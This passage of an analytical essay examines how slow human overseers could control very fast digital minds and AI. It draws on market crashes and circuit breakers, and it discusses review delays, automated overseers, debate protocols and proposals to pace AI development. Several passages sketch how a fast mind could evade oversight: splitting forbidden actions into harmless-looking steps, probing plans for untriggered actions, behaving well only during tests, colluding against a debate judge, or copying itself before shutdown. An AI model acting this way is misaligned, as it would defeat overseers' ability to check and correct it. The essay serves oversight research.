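The reader sees 576 documents a week whether the em writes 10,000 or 360,000, and would almost certainly notice within a week a bad habit that affects 1% of them. If the reader found no faults in a week when the em wrote 10,000 documents, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 50 were faulty. If one document in each week's 10,000 contained a serious mistake, the reader would take about four months on average to find one, and the em would have lived another 333 years by then.

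These odds are also optimistic, because they hold only if the reader recognises a fault on sight and each fault is visible within a single document. Checking a proof or a program usually takes much longer than reading it. If checking takes ten times as long, the reader covers 0.6% of the 10,000 documents instead of 6%.

Software companies already have a mild version of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a mid-sized company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output, measured by the number of code changes each engineer merged into the company's software per month. By the end of the study in April 2026, output per developer had reached 2.09 times the baseline, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

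The number of changes rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of all code changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| An AI reviewed the change | 19% | 84% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Humans approved the change without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

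The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. Together, the figures imply that the number of changes no human reviewed rose about ninefold. Doubling the output per developer was enough to cause this increase.

It is less clear whether the lost reviews did any harm. Developers merged about the same share of changes as before, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss some defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may have been good substitutes, or the human reviews may never have caught much. The company was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to adopt the tools, so AI may explain only part of the increase. The study's main estimate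 is that AI itself raised output 1.46-fold.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers also report that larger and more numerous code changes lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Some in the industry want humans to remain accountable at every step, while others see human review as the obstacle to faster work. The company StrongDM has instructed its AI agents that humans must not review code.

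### How control fails

Sandberg distinguishes three ways of losing control of a fast system. The controller may be unable to follow the system's state or work out the right response in time. Each part may work as intended while the whole system does not, because the parts interact in ways nobody planned. Or parts that need to act together may fall out of sync.

The SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by staff of the two main US market regulators, describes that day's Flash Crash. Major US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly.

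The flash crash began after people at a mutual fund company decided, at ordinary human speed, to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reproduces much of the regulators' timeline, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives details of the worst seconds.

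| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | E-mini prices fall by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and end up with only about 200 more than they started with |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders have fallen below 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
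| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and E-mini prices soon start to recover |
| 2:40–3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 other securities take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | E-mini prices are nearly back to where they were before the drop |

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. As these programs passed the same contracts back and forth, they raised the trading volume, and the selling program was set to sell more when volume rose. This could happen without any program malfunctioning. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders' behaviour did not change when prices fell. But the short-term traders in the study never held more than 6,000 contracts net between them, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000.

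Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover, because sell orders arrived when few people wanted to buy. The exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices, which undid much of that damage.

Traders could easily see prices falling on their screens, but understanding the crash took far longer. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a preliminary version of the findings was released on 18 May and the full version on 30 September, 147 days after a crash that took 36 minutes from the first sale to the recovery. Analysts continued to disagree about how the selling program had placed its orders. Nobody had to understand the crash to stop it, however, because the five-second pause followed a rule that the exchange had written in advance.

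Much smaller crashes can end before a person notices them. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) found 18,520 moves between 2006 and 2011 in which a share price shifted by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, changing at least ten times in the same direction. For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate.

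The sizes of these events followed a different statistical pattern when the events lasted less than about one second. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as the point where humans stop taking part and machines alone set prices. They argue that programs that trade this quickly have to be simple, so many of them use the same strategy and buy or sell at the same moment. In their model, typical price fluctuations are about 140 to 200 units when 1,000 traders share 16 strategies, and about 30 when there are many more strategies than traders.

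Later work casts doubt on that explanation. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of such events. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, examined 100 heavily traded US shares in each of 2014 and 2021 and found that, on average, the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices had begun to widen before an event started. They conclude that many events probably come from a brief shortage of orders, which humans or machines could cause by cancelling theirs.

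These accounts differ on what starts the events, but on all of them a human would be too late to stop one. Markets have still survived thousands of these events, because each usually moves the price of a single share slightly and for a moment. Being unable to intervene matters much less when the damage can only be small.

### How much time people would have

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes the same comparison between speed and response time, dividing possible transitions to machine superintelligence into slow, moderate and fast. A slow transition takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In Sandberg's summary, a slow transition leaves society ample time for considered responses, while in a fast one human decisions hardly matter. In a moderate transition, he adds, people may have no time to think deeply, but they can still carry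 out plans they made earlier.

Whether a transition is slow or fast also depends on who is responding. Suppose AI systems went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in 18 months. A company board that met every month would have 18 chances to change course. The European Union took 1,198 days to pass its AI Act, so at that pace it would still be negotiating when the transition ended. For a legislature, Bostrom's moderate transition could be practically the same as a fast one.

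Plans made in advance cover only the events that somebody foresaw. Sandberg thinks this is a danger with automatic market pauses, which stop the kinds of crash they were designed for but may let through any other kind, and so make people feel safer than they are.

Quick responses can also be wrong. In October 2013, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War to mark its fortieth anniversary. Some trading systems or traders reacted as though the tweet were news of a new war. Stopping to check would have prevented the mistake but delayed the trade. Sandberg concludes that the limit on how fast anyone should decide is often how much uncertainty they can accept, because thinking faster does not make information arrive sooner.

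### When slow oversight is enough

Overseers don't have to be as fast as what they oversee if the decisions that matter are few, slow and reversible. Shareholders who meet once a year can control executives this way, and a judge has to settle only the few contracts that end in a dispute. People are even content to have no say in some fast decisions. For example, an airbag's control unit decides within 15 to 30 milliseconds of a crash whether to inflate the bag, using a rule that engineers chose and tested long before.

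This kind of oversight works under certain conditions:

- The important decisions are few enough for humans to examine each one, and somebody can recognise them beforehand.
- Problems grow little between checks, so that rT stays small, or they soon reach a harmless limit.
- Humans can undo whatever happens between checks at a cost they can bear.
- The overseers get information they can understand and trust, and someone carries out their orders.

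Courts take steps to meet these conditions. Each side's lawyers look for mistakes in the other's case, so the judge does not have to search through everything. A judge can also order a company to stop what it is doing until the trial is over, which keeps the problem from growing. Shareholders rely on auditors for their information.

Oversight sometimes fails even at human speed. At the British bank Barings, one trader, Nick Leeson, hid losses that grew from £23 million at the end of 1993 to £208 million a year later, and to £827 million when the bank collapsed in February 1995. Annual accounts were too infrequent for losses that grew ninefold in a year and then fourfold in about eight weeks. A kilo-em would experience eight weeks in 81 minutes, although its losses would grow that quickly only if the market also moved quickly.

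Reversibility is the hardest condition to judge in advance. Sandberg warns that a quick decision can remove the chance to make a better one later, for instance by using up a resource or releasing information. But if people are already at risk, a slow and careful overseer may prolong the danger.

Speed gives overseers one advantage, which is that a fast system shows its internal faults sooner. A kilo-em on trial in a virtual office for a month would live through 83 years, including many situations that a human employee might never meet. Faults that appear only in dealings with the outside world would not show up any sooner.

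### A research team that reports once a day

If ten kilo-ems did research and sent a report to their human overseers every morning, they would each live through 2.7 years between reports. People who fund human research often accept a similar arrangement, committing money for three years or more and seeing only brief reports along the way.

The team would write about 14 million words a day. A 20,000-word report would take a person 83 minutes to read and would leave out more than 99.8% of that text. Whether such a report is enough for oversight depends mainly on what the team may do without asking permission.

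| What the team may do between reports | What could go wrong by morning | Is a daily check enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove theorems | The team spends 2.7 subjective years on a mistaken approach | Yes, because the overseers can discard the work |
| Design experiments that humans must approve | The team designs a harmful experiment | Yes, if the humans can assess the design |
| Change software that other people are using | A mistake that doubles every subjective month doubles 33 times | No |
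| Publish its findings | Dangerous information spreads | No, because nobody can recall it |

Mathematics is the easiest work for slow humans to oversee. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* describes isolated researchers who could lose months to groupthink. A team running a thousand times faster than humans might do worse if it heard from outsiders only once a day, which would be every 2.7 years in its subjective time. But the team could also ask questions during the day. If a human replied within ten minutes, the team would wait about a subjective week, much as people today wait for a slow correspondent.

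Checking the results might still take too long. If the overseers needed three days to verify each day's theorems, after 30 days they would have checked ten days' work. The other 20 days' work, or 55 subjective years' worth, would be unchecked, and the team would already have been building on it. The overseers could order the team to pause until they caught up, or accept that much of its work rested on unchecked results.

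Experiments suit slow oversight because laboratories are slow and expensive, which limits the number of decisions. With 20 proposals a day, the overseers would have 24 minutes for each. That may be enough to see which materials an experiment needs, what could escape and whether anyone could stop it, but it may be far too little to understand why the team wants to do it. If an expert needed three months to follow the theory behind a proposal, the team would experience 250 years while waiting for an answer.

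The overseers could refuse any experiment whose effects they could not assess. This rule would be sensible when nothing urgent depended on the answer, but much harder to keep during an epidemic, when the refused proposal might be a cure.

The team could also change gradually into something the overseers would never have accepted all at once, even if they found each report acceptable. After 30 days, the team would have lived through 82 years. Sandberg suggests that people, organisations and software can absorb only a limited amount of change before they lose what made them valuable, and that the amount of change matters more than the time it takes. Overseers could miss the accumulated change if they compared each report only with the previous one. They would also need to compare the team with how it was at the start, using the same questions and tasks each time.

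The daily report therefore works for a team that can think freely but has to wait for a human before doing anything consequential outside its computer. But a project that needs ten approvals in a row, each taking a day, will take at least ten days however fast the team thinks.

Competition would make it hard for a company to keep human approval, since dropping it could speed up decisions. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* argues that once an AI can use software tools even slightly better than a human, employers have a strong reason to replace the human. Sandberg also describes a model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI and safety work slows them down. The teams tend to cut back on safety, and they do so more when they know how far the others have got. A company that kept its daily check would have to trust its rivals to keep theirs, or persuade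 someone to enforce the check on all of them.

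## Ways to narrow the gap

A government could enforce a limit on how fast all digital minds run, or let them think at any speed but make some of their actions wait for a human.

### Speed limits

If every digital mind had to run at close to k = 1, humans could follow its work as they follow one another's. But the limit would remove most of the benefits of speed. A proof that needs three years of human thought would take about three years under the limit, while kilo-ems could finish it in about 26 hours.

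A speed limit does not reduce the amount of work to check, because a company could replace one kilo-em with a thousand copies at human speed. Overseers would have more time to react to the copies' mistakes, but checking the work would take as many readers as before.

To enforce the limit, inspectors would have to measure how many simulated milliseconds the program completes in each real millisecond, and make sure that no faster copy is running elsewhere. This is feasible while an em draws 14 megawatts, but would be much harder if future hardware fit in a cupboard. Counting chips would not work, because on present hardware an em needs the same 20,000 or so GPUs at any speed up to about k = 5.

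An AI that engineers built from scratch doesn't simulate a brain, so regulators can't measure its speed in simulated brain time. If the law capped its tokens per second, developers could get around the cap by training it to do more thinking per token.

### Making actions wait

Sandberg doubts that anyone could control the growth of technology in general, but he thinks governments can impose speed limits in particular places, such as compulsory delays on stock markets. The US stock exchange IEX already delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, partly by sending them through about 60 kilometres of coiled optical fibre.

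Some orders on the exchange automatically follow the market price. When prices change elsewhere, a very fast trader could buy at the old price before the exchange updates these orders. The coil delays incoming orders so that the exchange can update first. Nobody has to measure traders' speed, because every order must come in through the coil.

However, a person can't do anything in 350 microseconds. The coil protects slower traders by cancelling an advantage of a few microseconds, but a delay for human review would have to last minutes or days, and fast minds would keep thinking throughout. A kilo-em whose request was held for a day would have 2.7 subjective years to prepare for the reviewer's questions or look for a way around the review.

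An exchange could also collect orders and process them together at fixed times, so that arriving first within a batch would bring no advantage. But a kilo-em could still do a thousand times as much thinking as a human before each batch closed.

A delay would probably be most useful if it applied only to irreversible actions, such as publishing dangerous information. Even then, if each of ten kilo-ems asked for permission once per subjective month, reviewers would receive about 330 requests a day. At 24 minutes per request, a reviewer could handle 20 in an eight-hour day, so the team would need 17 reviewers. With fewer, the queue would grow every day, and reviewers would be under pressure to approve requests without reading them.

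Someone also has to decide which actions are irreversible. A fast mind could split a forbidden action into many harmless-looking steps, or describe it as routine. An exception for emergencies would save lives in some cases, but it would also give everyone a reason to declare emergencies.

### Why companies would break the rules

Suppose two companies compete for a contract worth $100 million. If both obey a speed limit, each has an even chance of winning. Running faster costs $20 million and guarantees the contract if the rival obeys. The table shows what one company can expect to earn.

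| | Rival obeys | Rival breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company obeys | $50 million | Nothing |
| Company breaks the limit | $80 million | $30 million |

A company earns $30 million more by breaking the limit, whatever its rival does. But if both companies break it, each is $20 million worse off than if both had obeyed. To prevent this, the expected fine has to exceed $30 million. If inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the fine itself has to exceed $300 million.

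In an ordinary market, companies stop buying speed when more of it would cost more than it earns. Sandberg explains that when the fastest competitor takes everything, it can pay to go beyond that point, at least for a while, to push out slower rivals. He cites claims that in finance, being one millisecond faster is worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

IEX has not ended the race for faster trading. Traders who dislike its delay can use another exchange, and IEX handles only a few per cent of US share trading. A rival exchange, NYSE American, copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it about two years later. A mandatory delay would be harder to avoid, but for digital minds it would have to apply to companies in other countries too.

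### Automatic brakes

A circuit breaker stops an activity as soon as some measurement crosses a limit. One helped to end the Flash Crash by pausing trading for five seconds. Circuit breakers can act at machine speed because people choose the limits beforehand.

Sandberg argues that a brake's trigger should be both necessary and sufficient for a stop. A trigger that is not sufficient causes false alarms, and one that is not necessary misses some emergencies. The trigger also has to rest on a good measurement. In a stock market, trading volumes and prices are sensible measures, but they can miss subtle changes in how different investments move together, which may be the real warning of a crisis.

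US markets have two main kinds of trading pause. One stops trading in an individual share or fund for at least five minutes if its price moves too far too quickly. The other stops trading across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%.

Both triggers worked poorly on 24 August 2015. The first was too easy to set off, and the exchanges paused 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times that day. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and normally trade at close to the value of that collection. Traders keep the two prices together by buying whichever is too cheap. With so many pauses, they could not easily compare the prices or trade on the difference, and some funds fell far below the value of their shares. The index never fell 7%, so the market-wide brake did not operate despite a morning of serious disorder.

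The market-wide brake did better in March 2020, when fears about the coronavirus pandemic set it off on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the index never reached the 13% limit. The index still closed 12% down on the 16th, but no one could expect a pause to cancel bad news. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the pauses.

A trading halt can also cause the panic it is meant to stop. In January 2016, China began pausing its stock market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing it for the day after a 7% fall. Because the two limits were so close, investors who saw the first pause had a strong reason to sell before the second limit stopped trading for the day. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days of the year, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities withdrew the rule.

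A brake that paused trading for 15 minutes would give a kilo-em more than ten subjective days to plan its next move. If the brake stopped the kilo-em's computer instead, the kilo-em would experience no time, and humans would have 15 minutes to catch up. Stopping the computer seems much more useful for oversight, provided that the kilo-em has not already copied itself somewhere else.

False alarms would also be more frequent. A trigger that went off by mistake once per subjective year would stop a kilo-em about 2.7 times a day. With a hundred kilo-ems, humans would face 274 false alarms a day and might soon begin restarting the computers without investigating.

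### Decisions made in advance

Some emergencies need a more specific response than stopping everything, and people can choose that response before the emergency begins. Japan's earthquake warning system, one of Sandberg's examples, stops trains before the shaking reaches them, without anyone having to discuss whether to brake. Sensors detect the earthquake near its source and send a radio signal, which travels far faster than the seismic waves.

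The rule works well because stopping a train unnecessarily does little harm. If a stop costs C and prevents a loss of L with probability p, it is worth making when

p > C/L

If an unnecessary stop costs $100,000 and an accident would cost $100 million, the train should brake whenever the chance of an accident exceeds 0.1%. Planners can take their time calculating this threshold, then have the computer apply it.

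Automatic rules are much more dangerous when they trigger actions that nobody can reverse. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm because he judged that a real attack would involve many more. A rule that launched Soviet missiles automatically on such a warning could have started a nuclear war.

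Advance decisions can also go out of date. A plan written a month ago would be 83 subjective years old for kilo-ems, who might have changed their tools, their organisation and the ways they could do harm. They could also study the plan and learn exactly which actions would not trigger it. The planners would have to revise it often and keep some of its triggers secret.

A plan also needs someone with the authority to carry it out. A night-shift engineer who is allowed to shut down a data centre without asking anyone could act within a minute. If she had to wake three executives first, the delay might cause even a perfect plan to fail.

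### Fast delegates

Humans could use an automated overseer that runs as fast as the minds it watches. It could read everything they wrote, stop them immediately and send humans only the cases it could not settle. This might be expensive, since a brain emulation hired to watch another could cost as much to run as the one it watched.

The main difficulty is trusting the overseer. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party acts for another who cannot fully check what it does. Sandberg points out that even a market circuit breaker is such an agent, because its designers cannot be sure it will do what they wanted. An overseer clever enough to judge a fast mind's work would be much harder to check than a circuit breaker.

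Adding more overseers helps only if they have different weaknesses. If two overseers each miss 10% of serious faults, independently of each other, only 1% will escape both. If the second were a copy of the first, it would miss nearly all the same faults. A copy of the worker would be an even worse choice, because it would know what the first overseer tended to overlook and might sympathise with the worker.

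Humans could test an overseer by planting faults in the work it checks. If it found all 300 planted faults, humans could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1% of faults of that kind. A fast overseer could take this test in minutes. But the result covers only the kinds of fault that humans thought of planting, and an overseer that recognised the test might behave better during it than afterwards.

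A fast overseer would also change with experience as it spent subjective years among those it oversaw. Its owners could restart it every morning from a tested copy. At a thousand times human speed, it would then never be more than 2.7 subjective years from its last test, but it would forget everything it had learned the day before.

### Checking long arguments by debate

In a method called debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges a small part of the argument. The AIs might keep each other honest if each gained by exposing the other's mistakes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, the number of human judgements does not have to grow with the length of the argument.

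The simplest version has three steps:

1. Alice, an AI, answers the question and writes out every step of her reasoning.
2. Bob, another AI, names one step that he says is wrong.
3. A human checks only that step. Bob wins if it is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by checking them all. He has no error to point out if every step is right. A kilo-em that wrote down its reasoning as fast as it could speak would need 625 full-time readers. A judge in a debate might read only one disputed passage of 100 words, which takes 25 seconds.

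Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much of the record the judge has to inspect. For a computation made of s simple logical operations, the answer is at most

log₂(s) + 3 bits

A computation with a trillion operations needs only 43 bits, 40 of which specify where the judge should look. This proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, whereas the 2023 proof requires honest debaters to do only somewhat more work than solving the problem would take.

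The 2023 result has other demanding assumptions. A human with enough time must be able to check the whole argument step by step, which rules out reasoning that no human could follow. The debaters must also be able to predict human judgements accurately.

When human judges disagree, the proof holds only if the final answer doesn't depend too heavily on small changes in their opinions. This sensitivity is measured by a number K. The number of judgements required grows with K² but not with the length of the argument, though it may still be large. With the constants in the published procedure, K = 1 would require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Those constants make the proof work and are probably much larger than necessary.

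### Arguments with a hidden flaw

The procedure above makes Alice write out everything, which can take a lot of work. In a shorter kind of debate, Alice divides her claim into a few parts, Bob chooses one to challenge, and they divide that part again until a human can judge what is left. However, a dishonest Alice can divide an easy question into parts that neither debater can answer.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a very large number is prime. A quick test shows Bob that it isn't, but not what divides it. Alice splits the possible divisors into ten ranges and claims that none contains an actual divisor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but finding out which could take longer than the age of the universe, so he has to guess and usually loses. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

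*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has Bob estimate how likely each part is to be true instead of finding the flaw. Alice then chooses a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and she gains only if she is right. In the example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, so she cannot reliably show that any estimate is wrong.

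This takes Bob a lot of computation. In the proof, the amount grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. That factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so in practice Alice would have to divide each claim into very few parts.

An honest Alice also needs a stable argument, in which small doubts about the parts do not create large doubts about the conclusion. For instance, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works and critics discredit a sixth of all the studies, most of the rest would still find that it works. A long proof is less suitable because one wrong step ruins it. If Alice halves a proof of about a million steps 20 times, the theorem guarantees her an average gain of only one two-millionth of the points at stake in the final judgement. Such a small reward would make it difficult to train an AI to be honest.

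A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) questions the need for two AIs. Debate assumes that they are equally able and that one of them is truthful, but both assumptions may be false. The paper proposes instead that a single AI should prove its answer to a human who checks a sample of the judgements behind it. This works if the answer would stay the same even if a small share of those judgements, say 1%, were wrong. The number of checks needed then depends on that share and hardly at all on the length of the computation. If the answer depends on every judgement being right, a small sample can't be enough, and earlier work has proved that no such method exists for all computations.

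These theorems show what debaters could achieve with the right strategies. They do not show that training would produce AIs that use those strategies, and they do not rule out two AIs cooperating against the judge. Debate also tests only whether an answer is correct, and an overseer of fast minds needs to know more than that.

Debate is attractive for overseeing fast minds because humans do their judging during training. The 2023 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses no human judgement once the AIs are at work. People accept the answer from one AI, Alice, unless a second AI, Bob, objects, so the check can run at full speed. But if Bob learned the wrong lesson in training, no human would be checking the answers it let through.

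### Uploaded overseers

Overseers could keep up better if they were ems. Humans might scan a few people they trusted, run the ems at high speed and put them in charge of checking AI systems. An em would understand human concerns without explanation, and its colleagues and past record would give humans reason to trust it.

Human brain emulation is unlikely to arrive in time, according to the 2026 analysis that estimated one emulation would need 20,000 GPUs. Max Schons, who worked on the 2025 survey of brain emulation, guesses that the first emulation of a human brain could come by the late 2040s, but says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. Many AI researchers expect AI to match humans well before then.

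Very capable AI could speed up the research, but much of the work is physical. Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons takes one to three months to mature. Researchers would then have to scan at least one mouse brain, check that the emulated mouse behaved like the original, and spend months on a human brain. According to the analysis, the research would take about six months if nearly everything worked the first time, though over a year is more realistic.

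The first uploaded overseers would also be too slow to keep up with a kilo-em. At k = 5, an em would cost $40,000 an hour and think 200 times more slowly than a kilo-em. It could read about 29% of what one kilo-em wrote in a week of ordinary notes and reports.

Trusting the em would also be difficult. Scanning destroys the brain, so the volunteer would have to die. Small errors in simulating how synapses change could alter the em's personality, much as drugs can, and according to the analysis it might be effectively drunk or insane. Even a perfect copy would be in a situation no human has experienced, so its past behaviour would be an uncertain guide to how it would act.

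According to the analysis, developers will also have studied and tested their AI systems far more thoroughly than any brain emulation. This objection is weaker than the one about lack of time, because the plan is meant for people who do not trust those systems. Uploaded overseers would be most useful if AI development stopped long enough for brain emulation to catch up.

### Slowing AI development

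Several proposals made in 2026 would slow the development of more capable AI systems, though not for the sake of ems. Slower development wouldn't necessarily slow a single mind's thinking, since a company could release one new model in ten years and run it at k = 1,000. But it would give people more calendar time to build and test everything described above.

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace. More than 1,200 people signed the letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's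 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The letter asked for the ability to slow down but did not yet call for a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that some signatories had doubts even about that. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the idea of pacing.

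Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September, writing that companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He added that progress would still seem fast. Under his plan, as described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards, and governments would seek a global agreement that included China. Once a model reached a certain level of ability, its developer might need evidence of specific safety properties before continuing.

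In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for a legal limit on how quickly AI could help build its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that when Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it already waits 14 days before using that model in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

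Such a wait has little effect on slow development but a large effect on very fast development. The table assumes that each model must help build the next and that nothing else happens during the wait.

| Time to build the next model | Generations a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 days | 122 | 21 | 3.9 |

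A 90-day wait for each new model would allow at most about four generations a year, however fast the AIs worked, and would give humans 90 days to study each one. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could continue the research during the wait. Companies could also make each generation a bigger improvement. Regulators would have to define what counts as a new model, since a developer could avoid the wait by calling a major advance an update.

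The exemption for safety work is an example of what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to those that reduce the danger. Sandberg recommends this approach for closing gaps between machines and their controllers. The exemption would be hard to enforce because research that makes an AI easier to control often makes it more useful too.

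Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), it moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to work such as safety and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller experiments continued. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay and he would extend it if progress on security was not good enough by January. Anthropic has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

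Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei's plan gives officials power over AI without explaining who would control the officials. He also thinks that rules written for companies with many lawyers would protect those companies from new competitors. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the plan asks for too little. Anthropic says it sets an example of responsible practice that other companies copy, but he considers its standards woefully inadequate and notes that the company is still racing towards superintelligence.

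OpenAI's leaders answered Amodei's second essay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits would not close the control gap by themselves, because a mind no smarter than a human could still think a thousand times faster.

Competition remains the most serious practical objection. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing its delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, Anthropic's delay alone would use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China.
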